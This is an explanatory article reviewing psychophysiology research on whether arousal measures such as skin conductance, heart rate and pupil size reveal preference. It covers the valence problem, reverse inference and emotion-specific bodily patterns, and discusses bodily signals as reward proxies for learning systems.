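# Does physiological arousal indicate preference? Fear, excitement and the use of bodily signals as rewards

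## What are arousal, valence and preference, and why use one to measure another?

Physiological arousal is the level of activation in a person's body and brain. Its signs include a faster heartbeat, damp palms and wider pupils, all of which sensors can record without the person having to report anything. Preference is what a person would choose over the available alternatives. Researchers and designers have tried to use arousal as evidence of preference, but people are highly aroused both by experiences they love and by ones they want to stop, which is an old problem in the psychology of emotion.

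Suppose two people ride the same roller coaster. Both riders' heart rates double, and their skin conductance rises by the same amount. One rejoins the queue afterward, while the other never rides again. A researcher who had only the recordings could not tell which rider would come back.

Heart rates like these are ordinary. *High g-Force Rollercoaster Rides Induce Sinus Tachycardia but No Cardiac Arrhythmias* (Pieles, Husk and colleagues, 2016) monitored the hearts of 20 healthy children at a theme park. Their heart rates averaged 81 beats per minute at rest, 126 in the minutes before a ride and 158 at the peak. Part of the rise came before the ride started, so speed and g-force cannot account for all of it. The researchers looked for dangerous heart rhythms and found none, but they did not report which children enjoyed themselves.

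Some laboratories use the same entertainment to frighten people. *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality* used a 90-second virtual roller coaster as a safe way to scare children and adolescents, and measured their skin conductance at the first drop. In *Too Real to Be Virtual*, a participant who was afraid of heights described sweating palms, palpitations and shortness of breath on a virtual ride, but someone who loves such rides might describe much the same sensations.

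### The autonomic nervous system and its measures

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and pupils, largely outside conscious control. Its sympathetic branch mobilises the body to meet a threat or challenge, and its parasympathetic branch promotes rest and recovery. Both are always active (Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023, *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*), and at rest the parasympathetic branch dominates. According to *A healthy heart is not a metronome*, the heart's pacemaker would run at about 107 beats per minute in a 20-year-old without autonomic input, yet the average resting rate is about 75. The vagus nerve, which carries parasympathetic signals to the heart, keeps the rate lower. The heart can therefore speed up because vagal activity falls, without any increase in sympathetic activity.

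The sympathetic and parasympathetic branches do not always move in opposite directions. Shaffer and Ginsberg (2017), in *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms*, point out that just after aerobic exercise, parasympathetic activity returns while sympathetic activity is still high. Michalska and Díaz (2025), in *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*, list four possible patterns in which the branches move in opposite directions, rise together, fall together or change independently. A researcher who reports "arousal" has always measured a particular organ, and different autonomic measures usually correlate only modestly, partly because the branches can combine in these different ways.

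Skin conductance is the most direct sympathetic measure in common use. A device applies a small voltage across two electrodes on the palm or fingers, and current flows more easily as the sweat glands there become active. Only sympathetic nerves supply these glands. A skin conductance response, the brief rise that follows a single event, peaks four to six seconds after the event begins, so responses to events in quick succession overlap. Sweat glands on the hands react more to psychological stimuli than to heat, according to *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing*. Heat still affects them, and *The Investigation of the Cardiovascular and Sudomotor Autonomic Nervous System* recommends keeping the room between 22 and 24°C with stable light and humidity. The glands also respond to novelty, so any large enough change in the surroundings, such as a door slamming,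 can set off a response.

A demanding task can also raise arousal. Francis, MacPherson and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomic Nervous System Responses During Perception of Masked Speech may Reflect Constructs*, had 14 adults listen to sentences and repeat them. Some sentences came in a clear natural voice, some in a synthetic voice, and some in a natural voice behind either noise or two other talkers. Listeners repeated similar numbers of words correctly in the three harder conditions and rated them as similarly demanding, but speech behind noise or other talkers provoked stronger bodily responses than synthetic speech did. The sample is small, but the sensors picked up a difference that was absent from the listeners' ratings and that is unlikely to reflect a preference for noise.

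Pulse amplitude, which Francis and colleagues also recorded, is the volume of blood in the fingertip at the peak of each heartbeat. Sympathetic activity narrows the small blood vessels, so pulse amplitude falls as arousal rises, though the change takes seconds to develop. Mental arithmetic reduces pulse amplitude, and it does so more when the load on working memory is greater. Cold hands also reduce it.

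Heart rate is harder to interpret because both branches drive it, at different speeds. Parasympathetic nerves act on the heart in under a second, while sympathetic nerves take more than five seconds. The direction of change is also hard to interpret, because the heart often slows for a few beats after a new or unpleasant stimulus but speeds up during a difficult mental task. Movement and posture, which both change when someone stands up to cheer, also have large effects because the brainstem centre that sets heart rate receives signals about limb position, blood chemistry and blood pressure.

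Heart rate variability is the fluctuation in the time between heartbeats. A common index, the root mean square of successive differences, is the square root of the average squared change from one interval to the next. If three successive intervals last 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds, the changes are 50 and −40, the mean of their squares is 2,050, and the index is about 45 milliseconds. The index mainly reflects parasympathetic activity. The parasympathetic branch acts within a second, but the conventional recording lasts five minutes, so the measure is a poor fit for a single scene in a film, though researchers have proposed windows as short as ten seconds. Heart rate also rises on the in-breath and falls on the out-breath, and Shaffer and Ginsberg explain that slow breathing can enlarge this swing without any change in vagus nerve firing.

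Both branches of the autonomic nervous system also control the pupil, which begins to react within about a second. Sympathetic nerves widen it and parasympathetic nerves narrow it. Mathôt (2018), in *Pupillometry*, distinguishes three responses. Pupils constrict in bright light, constrict when the eyes focus on something near, and dilate with arousal or mental effort. Arousal and mental load change the diameter by at most half a millimetre, according to *Current View of Diagnosing Small Fiber Neuropathy*, whereas going from light to dark can take it from 1.5 to 9 millimetres. A dark, frightening scene would therefore widen the pupil whatever the viewer felt. Researchers cannot simply subtract the effect of light, because emotional and mental activity weakens the light reflex itself, as Steinhauer and Roecklein note in *Standards in Pupillography*.

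### Valence and the map of feeling

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and none of these measures was designed to record it. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, placed valence and arousal at right angles on a two-dimensional map of feeling. Valence runs from displeasure on the left to pleasure on the right, and arousal runs from sleepiness at the bottom to high arousal at the top. To test the arrangement, he asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and used their answers to compute an angle for each word, with pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°.

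"Excited" was at 48.6°, midway between pleasure and arousal. "Afraid" was in the upper left, a little beyond "alarmed" (96.5°). "Bored" was in the lower left, between "sad" (207.5°) and "droopy" (256.6°), and "content" was in the lower right with "calm" (316.2°) and "serene" (328.6°). Fear and excitement are both high on the map, but on opposite sides. A sensor that tracked height on the map perfectly would separate fear from contentment and excitement from boredom, but it would be of little use for telling fear from excitement or boredom from contentment.

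The map describes felt arousal, which Russell took from the meanings of words and from people's reports about themselves. Bodily arousal is a different quantity, and Michalska and Díaz cite many studies in which bodily and reported emotional responses were only weakly aligned or not aligned at all. The map is also a simplification. When Russell analysed how 343 students said they had felt that day, two dimensions accounted for 45.8% of the variance in their answers, though some of the remaining variance came from unreliable answers to single words.

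In the same study, ratings of pleasure and arousal were almost uncorrelated across the 28 words (0.03). In the students' reports of their own state the correlation was 0.36, so the more aroused students tended to feel somewhat better. Using the students' data to infer pleasure from arousal in other people could be wrong, because the correlation could easily be negative among, for example, patients waiting for surgery.

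### Four senses of preference

The word "preference" is at least as ambiguous as "arousal". It can mean choice (what a person picks when other options are open), liking (the pleasure something gives), wanting (the motivation to get it) or considered judgement (what a person endorses after informed reflection). A person might want to go on a thrill ride, dislike it throughout, choose to pay for another go, and decide the next morning that it was a waste of money. Research on people who seek out fear shows that such conflicts do occur.

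Preference here means choice unless stated otherwise. An observer can see a choice, and choosing forces a comparison, which rating a single experience does not. But a choice depends on the options available. Someone who picks the roller coaster over standing in the rain might have picked the cinema over both. A choice also reflects everything that comes with the option. A visitor may decline a second ride only because of the two-hour queue, or accept it because of a dare.

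A preference is a comparison between at least two experiences, but a sensor gives a reading for only one at a time. Even with better sensors, a researcher would need a rule for ranking the options from these readings, and "more arousal means more preferred" is only one possible rule.

### Rewards and proxies

The choice of rule matters in practice when a machine acts on it. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error, the reward is a number that the system is trained to maximize over time. A program that selects film scenes might try one, receive a reward, and become more likely to select scenes that were followed by high rewards. Ideally the reward would measure how much the viewer prefers that scene to the others available. Nobody can measure that preference directly at every moment, so the designer uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

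Engineers have already built systems that learn from bodily signals, which are attractive proxies for preference partly because they are continuous. A 90-second ride yields one decision about whether to ride again, but more than 200 heartbeats at the peak rate that Pieles and colleagues recorded. The signals also require no effort from the person beyond wearing the sensor, whereas repeated questions interrupt the experience being measured.

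Another reason to measure bodily responses is the hope that people cannot easily fake them. Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, note that researchers regard these responses as automatic, fast and relatively unconscious. Their meta-analysis of 78 studies gives this some support. When experimenters told people to suppress a negative emotion or to think about its cause differently, the average effects on autonomic measures were rather small and varied greatly between studies. People still have some control, since anyone can slow their breathing. But limited control also makes it hard for people to correct a misleading signal. A viewer whose heart is pounding with dread cannot use the heart monitor to tell the system that the high reading doesn't indicate preference.

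A bodily signal can measure how aroused someone is without showing whether the arousal is pleasant or unpleasant. In *Bicyclist-evoked arousal and greater attention to bicyclists independently promote safer driving*, drivers in a simulator became more aroused when they met a cyclist, by an amount comparable to the changes that other researchers have found with threatening video clips and with erotica. A response of that size could therefore be pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers took it to be unpleasant because of what drivers had said about cyclists in questionnaires and earlier research.

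*Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* reports a similar pattern in collections of emotional pictures and words, which often form a U or a boomerang when plotted by valence and arousal. Very pleasant and very unpleasant items are both arousing, and neutral ones are less so. If we idealise arousal as the absolute value of valence, and valence runs from −10 to +10, then an arousal reading of 8 fits both a delightful ride and a dreadful one. Comparing the readings from two rides doesn't show which one a person prefers either. If the first ride produces an 8 and the second a 2, someone who finds both pleasant will choose the first, and someone who finds both unpleasant will choose the second.

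Whether arousal indicates preference is therefore two questions. The first is whether a larger bodily response means greater salience, which is how strongly something matters to a person, whether it is good or bad. The second is whether anything in the response shows direction, which is whether the person is drawn to the experience or wants to get away from it.

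## How closely does bodily arousal follow liking?

Psychologists have studied this question mostly by showing people photographs. Many use the International Affective Picture System, a library of photographs that earlier viewers rated for pleasantness and arousal. A researcher can pick pleasant and unpleasant photographs with similar arousal ratings and check whether the body responds to them differently. If bodily arousal followed liking, pleasant photographs would produce the largest responses, neutral ones smaller, and unpleasant ones the smallest.

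### Pleasant and unpleasant pictures

In *Looking at pictures*, Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993) showed people colour photographs for six seconds each while recording skin conductance, heart rate and the activity of two facial muscles. Skin conductance responses were larger for photographs that viewers rated more arousing, whereas facial muscle activity followed ratings of pleasantness. The researchers also sorted their measures into two groups that each rose and fell together. According to the textbook chapter *Physiological Measures of Emotion*, one group included skin conductance, reported arousal, interest and how long people chose to look at a picture, while the other included reported pleasantness.

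Viewing time is a kind of choice, but it may not reflect how pleasant people find a picture. People can stare at a photograph of a car crash without wanting to see another. A researcher who used viewing time to check whether skin conductance measures preference would find that the two agreed, and might wrongly conclude that both measure preference.

Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008), in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, showed 96 photographs of people to 27 students. On nine-point scales, the 32 pleasant photographs averaged 7.0 for pleasure and 5.5 for arousal, the 32 unpleasant ones 2.4 and 5.9, and the 32 neutral ones 4.9 and 3.4. The researchers showed everything in greyscale and equalised the brightness of the three groups, because light strongly affects pupil size.

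Skin conductance rose more for pleasant and unpleasant photographs than for neutral ones, though the evidence was weaker for the pleasant ones. The researchers then split the pleasant and unpleasant photographs each in half by arousal rating. In the more arousing halves, pleasant and unpleasant photographs produced equivalent skin conductance responses, both clearly larger than the response to neutral photographs. Pupil responses followed the same pattern.

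The pupil result contradicted Hess and Polt's famous 1960 report that pupils widen at pleasant pictures and narrow at unpleasant ones, which would have made the pupil a direct sign of liking. Other researchers had trouble replicating that report, and Bradley and colleagues note that the early work used very few pictures and people, as few as five of each.

Another laboratory found much the same using an infrared camera. In *Facial thermal variations*, Kosonogov, De Zorzi and colleagues (2017) recorded skin conductance and the temperature of the tip of the nose, which cools when sympathetic activity narrows the blood vessels in the skin. The 24 participants saw 60 photographs in sets of ten, with each set entirely pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Their noses cooled more, and their skin conductance responses were larger and more frequent, during pleasant and unpleasant sets than during neutral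 ones. Pleasant and unpleasant sets did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. For skin conductance, the p-values were 0.584 for response size and 0.789 for frequency, both above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

A study of 24 people can easily miss a small difference between the effects of pleasant and unpleasant pictures. But this one did find a difference between emotional and neutral pictures (p < 0.001), so any difference between pleasant and unpleasant ones is probably much smaller than that.

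In an experiment by Bradley, Codispoti and colleagues (2001), people had the largest skin conductance responses when they viewed pictures of threat, violent death and erotica. Choosing pictures for a viewer by skin conductance alone would therefore produce a mixture of all three. Balconi, Vanutelli and Finocchiaro (2014) found a similar mixture in children. In *Multilevel analysis of facial expressions of emotion and script*, they showed emotional faces and scenes to 26 children aged 6 to 11, and bodily measures rose mainly for anger, fear and happiness.

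Heart rate was a partial exception in the 2008 experiment. It slowed by an average of 1.76 beats per minute during unpleasant photographs, 0.87 during pleasant ones and 0.81 during neutral ones. This is some evidence that heart rate can distinguish unpleasant photographs from the rest, but a researcher could not have used it to tell which photographs the students liked and which they felt neutral about, because the slowing was nearly the same for both. Even the difference between pleasant and unpleasant photographs was less than one beat per minute, averaged over 27 people and dozens of photographs. Shifting in a chair could hide a difference of that size on any single viewing.

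### Gains, losses and the chance to act

Photographs are a mild test because they change heart rate by only one or two beats per minute, compared with the near doubling that Pieles and colleagues recorded on roller coasters, and because viewers have nothing to gain or lose. In *Both Predator and Prey*, Löw, Lang and colleagues (2008) put money at stake. Participants saw cues that signalled a possible win or a possible loss and appeared to move closer step by step. At the last step, a fast key press secured the win or prevented the loss. The researchers recorded brain potentials, heart rate, skin conductance and the startle reflex during the approach. *Additive Effects of Threat-of-Shock and Picture Valence on Startle Reflex Modulation* describes the patterns of physiological mobilization as similar for approaching gains and approaching losses.

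The similarity makes sense because participants had to watch the cue closely and prepare to press a key whether they stood to gain or lose money, and preparing to act is itself arousing.

*Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans* reports two experiments that help separate preparation from the value of the outcome. In the first, people awaited no electric shock, a shock they could avoid or one they could not. In the second, they awaited no reward, a reward they could achieve or one that was guaranteed. Before an avoidable shock, heart rate rose after the cue, fell during the wait and rose again at the end. This pattern was significantly stronger than before an inevitable shock or no shock. Heart rate followed a similar course before an achievable reward, but not before a guaranteed one.

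Most people would presumably prefer a guaranteed reward to one they might miss, and an avoidable shock to an inevitable one. Treating larger heart rate changes as a sign of preference would put the shock conditions in the right order but the reward conditions in the wrong one, and treating them as a sign of aversion would do the reverse. The chance to act explains both results better than either interpretation.

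*The neurocomputational link between defensive cardiac states and approach-avoidance arbitration under threat* compares heart rate with choices. Participants decided whether to approach or avoid offers that combined money with electric shocks. Their hearts slowed as they considered an offer, slightly more when they went on to avoid it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stronger slowing did go with stronger avoidance in response to shocks, so heart rate was related to how people weighed the danger.

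Threat can also push different bodily measures in opposite directions. In *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, skin conductance was higher under threat than in safety, while heart rate was lower. A researcher who averaged the two measures into a single arousal score might have concluded that the threat had little effect, because the rise in one would have offset the fall in the other.

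### Bodily signals and reported feelings

Averages over groups of pictures don't show how well a signal matches what one person feels about one picture. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, examined this trial by trial in 51 people who viewed 56 photographs. After each photograph, participants rated how it made them feel, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and how intense their reaction was, from very calm to very agitated. The researchers recorded pupil diameter, skin conductance and heart rate.

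Pupils were wider when people reported more arousal, and the valence ratings had no significant effect of their own. Heart rate slowed more when people felt worse, as in the 2008 experiment. Skin conductance rose with both reported arousal and reported displeasure, but neither rating was significant when the researchers put both into one statistical model. The photographs that people found unpleasant also tended to be the ones they found arousing, so the model could not separate the effects of the two ratings.

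How closely the signals matched reported arousal also depended on the feeling and the person. On average, pupil size tracked reported arousal more closely when people felt good, and skin conductance tracked it more closely when they felt bad. Some participants showed the opposite pattern for pupil size. Although both signals were related to felt arousal, the researchers could not predict one signal from the other on individual trials. A rule that converts skin conductance into felt arousal for one person could therefore fail for another, and whether the arousal was pleasant is a separate question.

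Cuve and colleagues then analyzed all the signals and ratings together and found two main dimensions. In the first, which accounted for 29% of the variance, bodily signals and reported feelings moved together. The second accounted for 25% and consisted almost entirely of bodily signals, as the ratings contributed less than 1%. Nearly half of the variation captured by the two dimensions therefore had little relation to what people reported feeling. The researchers suggest that the second dimension resembles the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or significant.

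A classifier trained on the two dimensions correctly classified photographs as negative, neutral or positive about 50% of the time on new data, compared with 33% by chance. That figure probably overstates what the sensors could do alone, because the first dimension included the participants' own ratings of how they felt. The second dimension, which was almost purely bodily, did not improve accuracy.

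In *Reproducible Physiological Features in Affective Computing*, Gargano, Machkour and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings of 30 people who had watched eight short videos, two each for relaxation, fear, amusement and boredom. The viewers had moved a joystick throughout to show how aroused and how pleasant they felt. The researchers computed 164 features from the heart and skin conductance recordings, such as average heart rate and the number of skin conductance peaks, and looked for those that were reliably related to average reported arousal.

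Among 164 features, some will match the ratings by chance. To guard against these false discoveries, the researchers added columns of random numbers as decoys. Their procedure selected the features and decoys that best explained the ratings, and stopped once it had selected a certain number of decoys. They repeated it 100 times with new decoys and kept only the real features that it selected often enough.

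Only the typical level of skin conductance and an estimate of the nerve activity that drives the sweat glands survived, however strictly the researchers limited false discoveries. None of the features computed from heartbeats alone survived, although they made up most of the list. The two surviving features together explained about 21% of the variance in reported arousal, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.45. Gargano and colleagues selected and tested the features on the same 240 observations, so the match would probably be weaker in new people. They searched only for features related to arousal and did not use the viewers' ratings of pleasantness.

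If skin conductance correlates with felt arousal at 0.45, its correlation with pleasure is probably small. Suppose that skin conductance is related to pleasure only through felt arousal, and that felt arousal and pleasure correlate at 0.36, as they did when Russell's students described their own state. The expected correlation between skin conductance and pleasure is then 0.45 × 0.36, or about 0.16, so skin conductance would account for less than 3% of the variance in pleasure. This is only a rough estimate, because the two correlations come from different people in different situations. Even the sign is uncertain, because among the photographs that Cuve and colleagues used, more arousal went with less pleasure.

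### Why a V-shaped relation defeats correlation

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). If both very pleasant and very unpleasant experiences are arousing, a graph of arousal against valence is shaped like a V, which no single straight line can describe.

If five equally common experiences have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and arousal equals the absolute value of valence, the arousal readings are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. To find the correlation, we first multiply each valence's difference from the average valence (0) by the matching arousal reading's difference from the average arousal (1.2). The products are −1.6, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 1.6, which add up to 0, so the correlation is also 0. Valence still determines arousal completely, so anyone who knew how a person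 felt could predict the sensor reading without error, but someone who saw only the correlation might think the two were unrelated.

If we drop the two negative items, the remaining valences are 0, 1 and 2, the arousal readings are also 0, 1 and 2, and the correlation is 1. If we drop the positive items instead, the correlation is −1. The same sensor on the same person can therefore appear to measure liking perfectly, disliking perfectly, or neither, depending on which items the researcher included.

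A test set can mislead even if it contains some disliked items. Suppose a researcher tests a sensor with nine items at each of the valences 0, 1 and 2, but only one item at −1 and one at −2. The correlation between valence and arousal is then 0.63, which many psychologists would call strong. The two disliked items are the only evidence of how the sensor behaves with things people dislike, but they would look like outliers in an otherwise good fit. If someone used the sensor where liked and disliked items were equally common, the correlation would fall to 0.

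Researchers can easily assemble a test set with few disliked items by accident, for example by testing a music player with songs from the participants' own collections or a film recommender with popular films. They also have good reasons to avoid distressing volunteers. But passing a test with so few disliked items shows only that a sensor can separate liked items from neutral ones.

Different choices of pictures have already produced conflicting results. In 1973 Libby, Lacey and Lacey reported that pupils widened more for pictures that slowed the heart more. Bradley and colleagues found no such link across their 96 photographs. They suspected that the older set had contained few pictures that were both pleasant and arousing, since those classed as pleasant seem to have included a view of a locomotive's wheels. When they removed the pleasant photographs from their own analysis, changes in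 heart rate and pupil size had a correlation of −0.33, almost identical to the −0.35 in the earlier study. Without pleasant photographs, both measures varied mainly between unpleasant and neutral ones, so they seemed to track the same thing.

Researchers can detect a V with two comparisons, which Kosonogov and colleagues made for each measure. To test for an effect of valence, they subtracted the response to pleasant pictures from the response to unpleasant ones. To test for an effect of arousal, they subtracted the response to neutral pictures from the average of the other two. In the five-item example, the first comparison gives 0 and the second gives a large difference.

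### Reasoning backward from the body

Experiments on arousal usually put people in a situation and record how their bodies respond. A system with only a sensor has to work backwards from the response to the state of mind that supposedly caused it, which is called reverse inference. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary analysed this problem for bodily signals in 1990, and the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack did so for brain imaging in 2006. Cuve and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a possible many-to-one relation, in which one pattern of bodily activity can accompany many feelings, and vice versa.

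The probability of high arousal given that someone likes an item can be very different from the probability that someone likes an item given high arousal. Most people with malaria have a fever, but in most countries very few people with a fever have malaria. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(liked | high arousal) = P(high arousal | liked) × P(liked) ÷ P(high arousal)

The last term covers high arousal from every source, so it has to include disliked and neutral items as well as liked ones.

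Suppose, using invented figures, that high arousal follows 70% of liked items, 70% of disliked items and 20% of neutral items. In one catalogue of 1,000 items, a viewer likes 50%, dislikes 20% and is neutral about 30%. In a second catalogue, the viewer likes 20%, dislikes 50% and is neutral about 30%.

| | First catalogue: items | First catalogue: high arousal | Second catalogue: items | Second catalogue: high arousal |
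|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 500 | 350 | 200 | 140 |
| Disliked | 200 | 140 | 500 | 350 |
| Neutral | 300 | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 |

In the first catalogue, 350 of the 550 high readings come from liked items, so the probability that the viewer likes an item given high arousal is about 64%. In the second, only 140 of the 550 do, so the probability is about 25%. Both catalogues produce 550 high readings, so counting them would not show which one the viewer had been watching.

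In both catalogues, a high reading makes a neutral item less likely, so the probability of liking rises from 50% to 64% in the first and from 20% to 25% in the second. But the reading doesn't help distinguish liked items from disliked ones. The first catalogue has five liked items for every two disliked ones, and the ratio is the same among items with high readings.

The ratio would change only if liked and disliked items produced high arousal at different rates. If high arousal followed 70% of liked items but only 50% of disliked ones, the probabilities would be about 69% in the first catalogue and 31% in the second. Even then, the contents of the catalogue would affect the probabilities far more than the arousal reading would.

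Real responses can be similar to the invented ones. In the experiment by Kosonogov and colleagues, an average of 58.3% of participants showed both a skin conductance response and a cooling of the nose during pleasant sets, compared with 62.5% during unpleasant sets and 22.9% during neutral ones. If we use these percentages in the two catalogues, the probability of liking given both responses is about 60% in the first and 23% in the second. The calculation treats a set of ten pictures as a single item and assumes that the viewer likes the pleasant sets and dislikes the unpleasant ones, but it shows that the problem does not depend on the invented numbers.

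The mix of liked and disliked items can differ between people as well as between catalogues. One viewer might like more of the films in a horror collection than another viewer does.

### Where arousal is informative

Bodily arousal is a reasonable measure of how intense an experience is. In *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response*, skin conductance responses grew as pictures became more emotionally intense, although the subject of the picture also mattered. In *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure*, participants performed a movement task for different amounts of money, and the amount affected their skin conductance both when they learned it and while they performed the task.

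The intensity of arousal can indicate preference when the researcher already knows from the situation whether a person would want the outcome or want to avoid it. Almost everyone prefers a large sum to a small one, so if skin conductance rises with the amount at stake, a researcher who knows that the money is a prize could use the response to guess which prize a person would choose. If the money were a fine, the same response would indicate which fine the person would most like to avoid.

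Prior knowledge can also be specific to a person. Suppose a viewer likes 80% of a catalogue, dislikes 5% and is neutral about the other 15%, and the invented response rates still apply. A high reading then comes from a liked item about 90% of the time, but the designer could be right 80% of the time without a sensor by assuming the viewer likes every item. For such a viewer, arousal is more useful for ranking the liked items than for detecting whether the viewer likes them.

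Even that ranking can be wrong, because people also like things that calm them. In the 2008 experiment by Bradley and colleagues, skin conductance and pupil size did not differ between neutral photographs and pleasant ones with lower arousal ratings. The V-shaped example leaves such items out by assuming that anything very pleasant is also very arousing. If someone enjoys both a quiet walk and a roller coaster but prefers the walk, the roller coaster would still rank higher. The sensor can also miss a response. Kosonogov and colleagues detected no skin conductance response in 41% of their trials, although each trial showed ten pictures over 40 seconds.

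A researcher can supply the missing direction by asking people only whether each experience was pleasant or unpleasant, then giving the arousal reading a plus or minus sign accordingly. In the five-item example, this recovers the valences exactly, and the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Facial muscle activity and the startle reflex might supply the sign without a question. But a wrong sign causes the largest errors for the strongest feelings. It moves the estimate for an item with an arousal of 1 from 1 to −1, or the reverse, and at an arousal of 2 it confuses the best experience in the set with the worst.

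## Do fear and excitement produce different patterns in the body?

Skin conductance and pupil size rise when something is arousing, whether or not the person likes it. Fear and excitement could still differ in how several bodily measures change together. If both sped up the heart, but fear cooled the fingers and excitement warmed them, a device could tell the two apart by recording finger temperature as well as heart rate. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether emotion categories such as fear, anger and excitement have distinct bodily patterns.

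### Three accounts of emotion

Basic emotion theory holds that people have a small set of emotions, each with its own pattern of autonomic activity. Its supporters generally agree on anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, compare these patterns to fingerprints. Just as a print varies with the pressure of the finger but still identifies its owner, the pattern for fear could vary slightly between episodes and still rule out the other emotions. Excitement is not on the usual list, so the theory makes no clear prediction about it. A supporter could count it as a form of happiness or as a separate emotion.

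In appraisal theories, an emotion begins with a person's evaluation of a situation, for example as harmful or beneficial. *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2019) explains that this evaluation produces an urge to act, and the autonomic nervous system supplies the energy for the action. Two people at the top of the same roller coaster might therefore show different bodily patterns if one considered the ride dangerous and the other expected to enjoy it. Their patterns might also be similar, since both have to brace for the drop.

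Psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion treats each emotion category as a set of varied episodes. The brain uses past experience to interpret what is happening and prepares the body for what the situation demands. Someone who is afraid may run, freeze or attack, and each makes different demands on the heart and lungs. People group these episodes as "fear" because doing so is useful. On this account, running from a dog might have more in common physically with running for a ball than with freezing at a noise in the night.

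Under all three accounts, the body can change, on average, during fear. They differ on how much the change varies between episodes and on whether any of it is unique to fear. According to Siegel and colleagues, basic emotion theory predicts little variation around a pattern that no other emotion shares, while the theory of constructed emotion predicts a lot of variation and much overlap between emotions. They group appraisal theories with basic emotion theory if an evaluation triggers the emotion, and with constructed emotion if evaluations only describe it.

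Siegel and colleagues argue that the theory of distinct patterns is hard to disprove because its supporters attribute variation to measurement error or to people controlling their emotions. But the theory of constructed emotion is also hard to disprove. It is compatible with fear having no distinctive average pattern, and also with fear having one, as long as individual episodes vary widely around it. Poor measurement would also produce wide variation.

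### From James to Kreibig

In the 1880s the psychologist William James proposed that the body changes first and that an emotion is the feeling of those changes. If he was right, emotions that feel different should involve different changes in the body. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that the internal organs respond too slowly to produce emotions, and that they respond in much the same way in very different states. Cannon's idea of undifferentiated arousal later influenced the two-factor theory, in which people use their circumstances to work out what they are feeling.

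Wu and colleagues credit James with the idea that each emotion has a unique bodily pattern. Siegel and colleagues cite him in support of the opposite view, because he also denied that one set of bodily changes could identify every case of an emotion. For example, he remarked that fear of getting wet is not the same as fear of a bear.

In 1983, Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Wallace Friesen revived the search for distinct bodily patterns with a study of six emotions in 16 people. Participants either moved their facial muscles, one at a time, into the expression for an emotion or relived an emotional experience. The researchers reported that heart rate and finger temperature together separated several of the emotions, including anger from fear. The evidence for separating fear from happiness seems weaker in the figures that Siegel and colleagues later extracted. On a scale where 0 means no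 change from baseline, the heart rate effect was 0.25 for anger, 0.13 for fear and 0.09 for happiness. With 16 participants, chance could easily produce the 0.04 gap between fear and happiness.

In 2010, Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 experiments covering 16 emotions. She listed the most common direction of change for each bodily measure in each emotion and concluded that there was strong evidence of distinct patterns. Siegel and colleagues object that she gave small studies as much weight as large ones and did not define what counted as the most common response. They also note that she put little emphasis on comparing emotions with one another. Such comparisons matter because a rise in heart rate doesn't distinguish fear from joy if most studies of each emotion find one.

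### What 202 studies found

Siegel and colleagues statistically combined the results of 202 laboratory studies, selected from 1,203 records. In these studies, published between 1950 and 2013, researchers induced an emotion in healthy adults and compared autonomic activity with a resting baseline. Siegel and colleagues divided the average change in each measure by its standard deviation, so an effect of 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation. They gave larger studies more weight, and their model separated the variation between studies, the variation between results within a study, and chance.

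The table gives the average effects for fear and happiness, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Fear | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.49 (0.23 to 0.76) | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.52) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.57 (0.12 to 1.04) | 0.37 (−0.01 to 0.76) |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.14 (−0.31 to 0.60) | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.88) |
| Breathing rate | 0.91 (0.31 to 1.58) | 0.47 (0.13 to 0.83) |
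| Skin conductance level | 0.19 (−0.16 to 0.55) | 0.35 (0.10 to 0.62) |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.03) | 0.50 (0.12 to 0.89) |

Every measure rose on average in both emotions, and the intervals overlap in every row. Skin conductance responses were especially poor at distinguishing emotions, since the average effects for anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness all fell between 0.45 and 0.61. Neutral material produced an effect of 0.15.

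Two emotions can differ even when their intervals overlap. The largest gap in the table is for breathing rate, where the average for fear is 0.44 higher than the average for happiness. If we treat the two averages as independent, the interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.2, so the data are compatible with no difference or a large one. Only six results for fear and nine for happiness included breathing rate.

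Results for fear also varied a great deal. Real differences between results, rather than chance, accounted for about 83% of the variability in the heart rate effects and 95% in the breathing rate effects. The figures for happiness were 34% and 22%. The average heart rate change in fear is therefore a poor guide to the result of the next fear experiment.

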